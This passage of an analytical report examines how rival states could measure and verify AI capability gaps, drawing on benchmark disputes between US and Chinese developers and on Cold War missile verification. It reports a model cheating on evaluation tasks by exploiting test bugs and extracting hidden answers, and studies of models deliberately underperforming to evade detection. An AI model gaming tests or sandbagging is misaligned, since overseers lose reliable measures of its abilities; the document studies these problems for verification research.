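so a defender of DeepSeek might reply — that tuning can be the whole story, and the table gives the defender some support. CTF-Archive is public, yet V4 does worst on it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows nearly the same pattern as V4, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified may simply be a test on which strong and middling models get similar scores. It seems likely that V4 is weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks and that DeepSeek's choice of tests hid this, whether or not anyone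 meant it to.

The table also shows a weakness in CAISI's method. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, though CAISI rates it 199 points lower. In a one-parameter statistical model, the more capable AI should have better odds on every task. Some of V4's leads are small enough to be noise, but a single θ can't represent an AI that matches its rival in mathematics and falls far behind in hacking.

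A similar dispute arose over GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months old at the time, so the claim implied a gap of two months at most. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities six months behind. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, but on cyber tasks it was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

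CAISI and the Chinese developers can evidently get the same result when they run the same test, but they disagree about which tests to run. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, and Z.ai's on that test and a mathematics test, to check that it had set the models up properly. It also used a prompt Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

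The gap is smaller on some other tests. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index has no separate category for cyber, where V4 did worst in CAISI's tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the end of April, V4 scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb converted the company's scores into months and found V4 level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made it 2.2 months behind. DeepSeek wasn't involved in that calculation, so its own two-month figure can't be dismissed as boasting.

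### Can the other side check a secret test?

Held-out tests are harder to cheat on, but the rival has to place a lot of trust in whoever runs them. A Chinese official who hears that V4 failed more than half of PortBench can't see the tasks, rerun them or find out whether they happen to suit American models. CAISI could also, in principle, have run twenty tests and published only the nine that made V4 look worst.

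CAISI answers that last charge by saying that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. That is good practice, but a Chinese examiner would have to take CAISI's word for it, and an institute can still choose tests in advance that it expects its own country's models to do well on. Trust also seems limited. Huxiu introduced its translation of the CNAS report with a warning that the report reflects American inferences, not objective fact, even though the report acknowledges that China is catching up fast.

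A fixed suite also becomes outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set for all models, old and new, is a mistake. For example, V4 and GPT-5.5 both score 96% or more on all three mathematics tests in the table, so those tests barely distinguish between them.

Item response theory makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that some other models took both. The results from those other models put the two sets of tasks on the same scale, and CAISI keeps results from several older benchmarks for this purpose. Even so, the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months in May to six in July may be partly due to a change of tests. By July, CAISI's list no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed by 33 points, and it had gained a new hacking benchmark.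 Rivals who agreed on a suite would also need to agree on how to replace it.

### Turning scores into months

People who agree on the scores can still disagree about how many months separate American and Chinese models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and measures the time since the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The daily gaps since 2023 average seven months.

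The 14-month maximum comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, an American model from March 2023. The calculation uses models released up to December 2025, so it gives little information about Chinese models released in 2026.

With this method, the gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. The measured gap is therefore smallest soon after a Chinese launch, which is when CAISI tested V4, and largest just before the next one. A treaty that set a margin of six months, for example, would have to specify when to measure, or the parties could drift in and out of compliance without either having done anything.

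The measured gap also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. In its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which meant repeatedly sampling from the real benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the index for each sample. Epoch counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which gave an average gap of four months. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months.

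The 5% rule favors the follower, since a model can count as level even if it loses in 95% of the redrawn sets. That may suit a statistician who wants strong evidence before declaring a difference, but a government worried about falling behind would want strong evidence before anyone declared the two sides level.

Frontier models also appear at irregular intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways to deal with this. Matching the follower with the leader's next stronger model makes the gap too short, and matching it with the next weaker one makes the gap too long. The third way is to draw smooth trend lines through both countries' models and measure the distance between the lines.

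The estimated gap can change by months depending on which American model a Chinese model is matched with. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Matching it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scores 153.5, gives a gap of five months. Matching it with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0, gives a gap of more than eight months. The three scores span 3.5 points, and each is uncertain by several points.

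scaling01 prefers trend lines, because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. Their drawback is that they smooth over sudden changes, including the kind of leap that a worried rival would most want to notice. CAISI's July report uses straight lines that start with OpenAI's o1, the first of the *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

All these methods date each model from its release. Epoch warns that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models, which would make the true gap larger than the published one.

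### What does a gap of 2.7% mean?

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gives the gap as 2.7%, which sounds far smaller than eight months. The figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the 2.7% is a gap of 39 points divided by a rating of 1,464.

The division has no useful meaning because Arena's scale has no true zero, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. Only differences between ratings predict votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4%.

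On both Arena's and CAISI's scales, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so Arena's 39-point gap means odds of about 1.25 to 1 (10^(39/400)). Voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This small gap measures which answers people like on questions they choose themselves, while CAISI's 460-point gap measures ability to solve hard tasks. Two models that write equally pleasant emails may still differ enormously at breaking into a computer network.

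In October, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had fallen to 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. It compared scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The state-run newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the 3% gap the lowest on record.

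In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Calculated the same way as the 3% gap in October, the gap was now 28%. China can't have fallen that far behind in seven weeks. Anthropic had released a better model, but the two figures also came from different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index in a way that put Chinese models slightly further behind.

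Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months, partly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. This projection starts from the software organisation Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, which was for open-weight models in general.

### Who can test whose models?

The two countries don't have equal access to each other's models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so it could repeat tests freely without revealing its questions to either Chinese company. It reached the American models through their developers' services, but for the capability tests it used special versions of three of them (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) without *system-level safeguards*, which are filters around a model that block dangerous requests. These versions still had the safeguards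 that developers build in by training a model to refuse.

The public versions of the same American models have the filters on. Without a special arrangement, a Chinese institute could at best test those versions, and every blocked request would count as a failure. The institute would probably underestimate the models' hacking skills, perhaps badly, and it couldn't tell how much of a low score came from the filters. American and Chinese institutes could therefore run honest tests of the same American model and report very different results.

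Chinese developers may still have had plenty of contact with American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies said Chinese companies had been extracting capabilities from American models by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, someone in China has been able to ask American models a great many questions, and the answers would give at least a rough idea of how good the models are. But that is a poor substitute for agreed access. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and those defences might also hinder a Chinese institute that only wanted to measure the model.

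In a negotiation, this imbalance could give China a good reason to want joint testing, since it has more to learn from it. The United States might see little reason to give up an advantage that requires no concessions from it, unless Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

### A test that two governments share

Britain and the United States have shown that two governments can use one set of tests on a model from a third country. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the two countries' institutes published a joint study of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world for general intelligence soon after its release. The Korea Times reports that it had dropped to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

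They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. A model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each weakness. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

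They also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven. Nobody defends the simulated network, so completing the attack would not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

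A model that ranked third in the world on a general index was thus well behind the leaders at hacking, and the US and UK governments both endorsed that finding. Their separate results for GLM-5.2 had already agreed fairly well. CAISI's comparison implied a gap of about four months on cyber tasks, and UK AISI estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 together.

It was easier for the two institutes to agree than it would be for rivals, because Britain and the United States are allies and neither was testing its own model against the other's. The study was also narrow. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores, and the institutes did not convert it into months. They ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the study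 came out, so the testers presumably couldn't yet download K3 and run it themselves. Anyone testing a closed American model without its developer's help has the same problem.

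## Can a capability be measured if its owner hides or exaggerates it?

The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 knew which model they were testing, and its developer had already released it. A rival with something to hide won't make testing so easy. Suppose South is trying to judge North's level from what North reveals by accident or chooses to show.

| What South sees | What South can conclude | What South still doesn't know |
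|---|---|---|
| North releases a model | North has at least this much capability, and South can repeat the test with its own tasks | Whether North has a better model, or sells a reduced version of one |
| North shows a result from an unreleased model | North managed this at least once | What it cost, how much people helped, how often the model failed |
| Someone leaks a result | Somebody believes, or wants others to believe, that North has reached some level | Whether it is true, and whether North planted it |
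| North refuses a test | Very little, if North would have other reasons to refuse | Whether North is hiding a lead, a weakness or ordinary trade secrets |

Even weak evidence of a rival's capability can lead a laboratory to spend heavily. OpenAI has said that it set its best model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each, only after hearing that its competitor Anthropic had solved at least one (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). It then spent millions of dollars on computing.

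South learns more from North's refusal to take a test if North would have little reason to refuse when it had no lead to hide. In an invented example, South thinks there is a 20% chance that North is hiding a large lead. North refuses a test 80% of the time if it has a lead to hide, and 60% of the time if it has none, because the test might expose its methods or show that it is behind. In 1,000 such cases, North would refuse 640 times and be hiding a lead in 160 of them, so a refusal raises South's suspicion only from 20% to 25%. If the test revealed only the score, North might refuse just 10% of the time when it had no lead, and still 80% of the time when it had one. A refusal would then raise South's suspicion to 67%.

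### How far apart honest scores can be

Testers may not get a usable number even when a developer cooperates. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it unusually good access, including a version of the model without guardrails and a view of its raw reasoning. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

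Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules of the task, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depends on how one treats those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
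| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol's result would be more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6.

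It's hard to say whether an attempt should count as a failure or a success when the model cheats. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its capability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use, although finding holes in software is also a skill, and one a rival would want to know about. Two governments could agree on the tasks, watch the same attempts and still disagree about the score.

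METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, so the evidence for an upper bound came partly from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on private information.

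The harness made a similar difference in September, when GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions that people can always solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose. With these features and its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

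ARC Prize, which runs the test, now publishes and labels both kinds of score, but not everyone distinguishes between them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had also printed that comparison.

Outsiders may not know which settings to try. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how its model Sol improved once the company used its own harness. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, careful outsiders might have kept reporting a third of the score Sol could get. A developer can therefore make its model look weaker without faking anything, by not telling testers how best to run it.

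Scores can also be too high. *How far behind are open models* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This difference is consistent with developers tuning their models to public tests, though the private ones may also cover different skills. This kind of exaggeration is easier to deal with than concealment, because a rival that can use the model can test it on new questions.

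### Models that outsiders can't use

Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still couldn't use it four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software by itself, and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix them.

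Outsiders could see some effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Such a jump suggests that someone has a powerful new tool, but it's a poor measure of how powerful the tool is, because the organisations may also have been looking harder, perhaps with other models as well. Outsiders would also have struggled to guess the cause without Anthropic's announcement.

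Mythos is a fairly mild case of concealment, since Anthropic published test results about a month after it began using the model. Much less is public about the OpenAI model that produced 722 mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI published the manuscripts in October 2026 but gave no release date for the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. A rival that counted only released models would miss both OpenAI models.

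A delay can have causes other than someone hiding a lead. AI Futures Notes lists several such delays, including those caused by American export controls on Claude Fable and government restrictions on GPT-5.6.

Nobody seems to have systematically measured the usual delay before release, so estimates rest on a few cases. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, says that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Buck's main figure is 2.5 months, but that is his guess at how far ahead insiders are in knowledge useful for safety, not an estimate of the gap between internal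 and public models.

Buck thinks competition has shortened the delays, because a company can't hold back a leading model for long when others are close behind. He expects this to reverse if one company pulls well ahead, for instance because its models are speeding up its own research. That would make verification harder, since public releases would become a worse guide to capability just as the gap became more dangerous. Other researchers also expect more secrecy. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one they never released.

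These delays affect any estimate of a capability gap based on release dates. Suppose South releases a model today that matches one North released six months ago. If North had its model for four months before release and South had its own for one, North reached that level 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 months before South did. If North waited ten months, as OpenAI did with o1, the gap is 15 months. South has to guess North's delay because it knows only its own.

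Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report their internal models' scores on a few benchmarks at every major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Developers would send the more sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties, so a foreign rival would see only summaries. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a company revealed a big shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel they had to make the same shift.

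### When a model holds back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately scored below their real ability. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a better score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This method also requires a degree of control over the model that a rival would be reluctant to grant.

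A low score is evidence of low capability only to the extent that the examiners would have detected deliberate underperformance. Suppose South initially thinks there is a 20% chance that North scored low on purpose, and South's examiners find no sign of it. If they catch 90% of such cases and never flag a genuine score, the chance falls to about 2%. If they catch only half, it falls to 11%, which may still be too high for a government that thinks its survival depends on the answer.

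Good behaviour is also ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment came to light, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. METR said it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

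### Proofs that anyone can check

South doesn't need to trust North if it can check North's demonstration itself. A mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, comes close to allowing this. Although finding the proof may take enormous effort, a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before, and South can run that check on its own machines.

Ordinary written proofs are much weaker evidence. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that when an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems in February 2026, experts judged at least five of its answers likely to be correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. A withheld proof is weaker still. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had solved part of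 another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

A machine-checked proof also reveals very little about how the model works. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids, is 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed it was correct but could gain hardly any understanding from it. That is bad for mathematics but useful to anyone who wants to demonstrate a capability without explaining it.

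A Lean check covers only the formal theorem, and the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have thought the original argument was sound.

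OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has similar mismatches. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, and the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker claim with a different proof. These mismatches matter less to a rival judging capability than to mathematicians. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so somebody or something at OpenAI found one. South's experts would have to check that the formal statement of the theorem was the right one, but the computer could check the proof.

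They still wouldn't know what the proof had cost. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that the Navier–Stokes solution took a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. Nearly all the results published in October came from one agent answering one prompt, with an average of about three hours' computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. The difference is enormous, but the Lean checker would give the same verdict either way. (Even a published price can confuse people. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the tokens for ten earlier solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, while the programmer Simon Willison, in Willison (2026), took this as the price of each.)

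South also can't tell how much people helped. OpenAI says its system produced the mathematical arguments in those ten papers and that people helped write them up. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem in the October results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the claims about single prompts as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. An academic has suggested that the Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he were right, the proof would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence of the model's capability.

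OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported that it solved 372, or 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says that only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code. The company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. South can't tell whether the model came close on those or made no progress, which would help a great deal in predicting what a slightly better version could do.

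An impressive result may not require a new model. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already use. Knowing by then that the conjecture was false probably helped. The second result therefore doesn't establish that the two models were equally good, but OpenAI's announcement alone wasn't enough to establish that the unreleased one was better.

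### Why some capabilities stay secret

Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study military capabilities that work best when the enemy doesn't know about them. A state that keeps such a capability secret gains no political influence from it, because rivals don't know how strong the state is. If the state reveals the capability, rivals may find a way to counter it. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively, and when the capability can potentially be duplicated, presumably because they then lose less if it stops working. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the further risk that the technology will spread.

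The theory may fit companies less well, but it suggests why AI developers might demonstrate mathematics more readily than some other skills. Nobody can take countermeasures against a theorem, whereas a particular way into a rival's computer network may stop working as soon as the rival hears about it. A developer can avoid this by announcing that its model is good at finding weaknesses without listing the ones it has found, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but then outsiders have less to check.

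North's demonstrations are therefore a biased sample of what it can do. If North never demonstrates advanced mathematics while its competitors do so every month, South might reasonably suspect that North can't do it. But South learns almost nothing if North never demonstrates an attack on a well-defended network, because North would keep such an ability secret if it had it.

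## How did Cold War rivals compare forces they could not inspect?

From 1957 to 1961, American officials tried to work out how many missiles the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. They knew it had a working intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), because it announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched two satellites that autumn. In February 1959, Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter declassified in 2011.

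### The missile gap

Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the *missile gap*. Spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, so analysts worked from clues such as the number of test flights. A panel of engineers and officers had expected 20 to 30 flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August it knew of only 15 and concluded that the Soviets were not in a great hurry. Analysts also guessed at the number of factories making missiles. For the estimate that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, they assumed one factory in the low forecast and two in the high forecast.

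| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Even the low forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts understandably assumed that they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge and could not stay fueled for long, so Soviet leaders chose to build only a few while they waited for a smaller missile. Although the tests were good evidence of what Soviet engineers could build, analysts could not reliably infer from them how many missiles the Soviets had.

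Some analysts were puzzled that they couldn't find evidence of a large Soviet missile force. Using information from American contractors, they calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be hard to hide. In spring 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. The Air Force concluded that the search had missed the missiles. In May, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph some of the suspected sites, and the flights stopped.

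Without new photographs, the agencies' forecasts diverged further. In August 1960, the Army and Navy forecast 200 launchers for mid-1963, the director of the CIA forecast 400, and the Air Force forecast 700. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter note that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

Better evidence began to arrive the same month, when an American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. In April 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By summer, satellite photographs showed new launch sites under construction.

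In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, explains how they chose the range. The low end allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps one other site, and the high end added a few sites that nobody had found. The analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They also knew that the sites were large, depended on railways and took about two years to build.

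This argument supported an upper limit, which no number of missile tests could have done. It worked because the analysts knew roughly where missiles would have to be and what a missile site would look like. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961. One of its reasons was that it took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of a strong missile force, an inference that makes a government easy to bluff.

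### Protecting the satellites

Satellites also let each side check an agreement without visiting the other country. That mattered because Washington and Moscow had failed in 1963 to agree on how many inspections a full ban on nuclear tests would need. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reproduces a State Department account of intensive research into verification without access to the other side's territory.

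In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, as NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear threats, summarises it, and Article V of the Interim Agreement both contain the same three rules:

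- Each party uses its own national technical means to check that the other is complying, in a way consistent with international law.
- Neither party interferes with the other's national technical means when the other uses them in this way.
- Neither party uses *deliberate* concealment that impedes this checking.

The agreements barred the Soviet Union from blinding an American satellite that was counting missile silos, or from hiding a silo under a false roof. They still allowed ordinary secrecy, because Article V did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Builders could keep using the shelters they had always used. Neither agreement listed the technical means it protected, so neither government had to discuss its spy satellites in public.

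Besides satellites, the two governments used seismometers to detect underground nuclear tests, though they argued for years about how to interpret the readings. Listening posts picked up *telemetry*, the data on speed, engines and other matters that a missile radios to its makers during a test flight. The other side could use this data to work out how heavy a load the missile could carry.

If the missile's makers encrypted the telemetry, the listeners would learn much less. A "common understanding" accompanying the SALT II treaty (1979), in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This compromise was sensible but hard to enforce, because an American analyst who couldn't read a Soviet signal would have trouble proving that it contained anything the treaty entitled him to know.

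### Why they counted launchers

The SALT negotiators used the launcher as their main unit. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that fires a missile, and silos can be counted from satellite images. SALT II defined an ICBM launcher as a land-based launcher for missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the continental Soviet Union.

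A count of launchers is at best a rough guide to destructive power. By the 1970s, one missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). Suppose North and South each have 1,000 silos, but North's missiles carry one warhead each and South's carry three. They have equal launcher counts, but South has 3,000 warheads to North's 1,000.

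Accuracy matters even more against a well-protected target such as a silo. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy one is proportional to

Y^(2/3) / d²,

where Y is the size of the explosion and d is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving d multiplies the result by four. To get the same improvement from a bigger bomb, engineers would have to make the explosion eight times as large, since 8^(2/3) = 4. No photograph of a closed silo shows either the number of warheads inside or how accurately they would land.

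SALT II addressed part of this problem by counting launchers by type. If a side had developed and tested a type of launcher for missiles with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as holding one, even though some could hold single-warhead missiles. Both governments preferred this rule, despite its unfairness, because they could check it from space, while a fair rule would have required inspectors to open the missiles.

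### Negotiating parity

The numbers in the Interim Agreement were plainly unequal. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

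At the start, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers, 38% more than the United States, which had 1,710. (The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* gives the Soviet total as 2,348.) Either side could add submarine tubes only by giving up older launchers.

The United States accepted this partly because it was ahead in areas the agreement left out. It had more long-range bombers and had begun to put multiple warheads on its missiles. But leaving out multiple warheads also weakened the freeze, since both countries could keep adding warheads without adding launchers.

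American officials also argued, in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), that the fair comparison was with what the Soviets would otherwise have built. The Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The United States could not have put a new type of submarine to sea before 1978. The argument may well have been right, but it relied on a forecast of Soviet production, and American forecasts of this kind had a poor record. The notes concede that the Soviets perhaps never intended to build more ICBMs.

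The Americans wanted equal numbers in the next treaty, according to the history of the negotiations that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces. President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on them at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and long-range bombers in total, and up to 1,320 of these could have multiple warheads. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records the same ceilings in SALT II. The United States never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing, but each government said it would comply as long as the other did. The Americans dropped that commitment in 1986.

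Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a total of 2,400, in a unit that both could count, and called the result equality, although nobody had measured the two forces and found them equal. A bomber, a missile with one warhead and a missile with ten each counted as one toward the total.

### The talks that could not count soldiers

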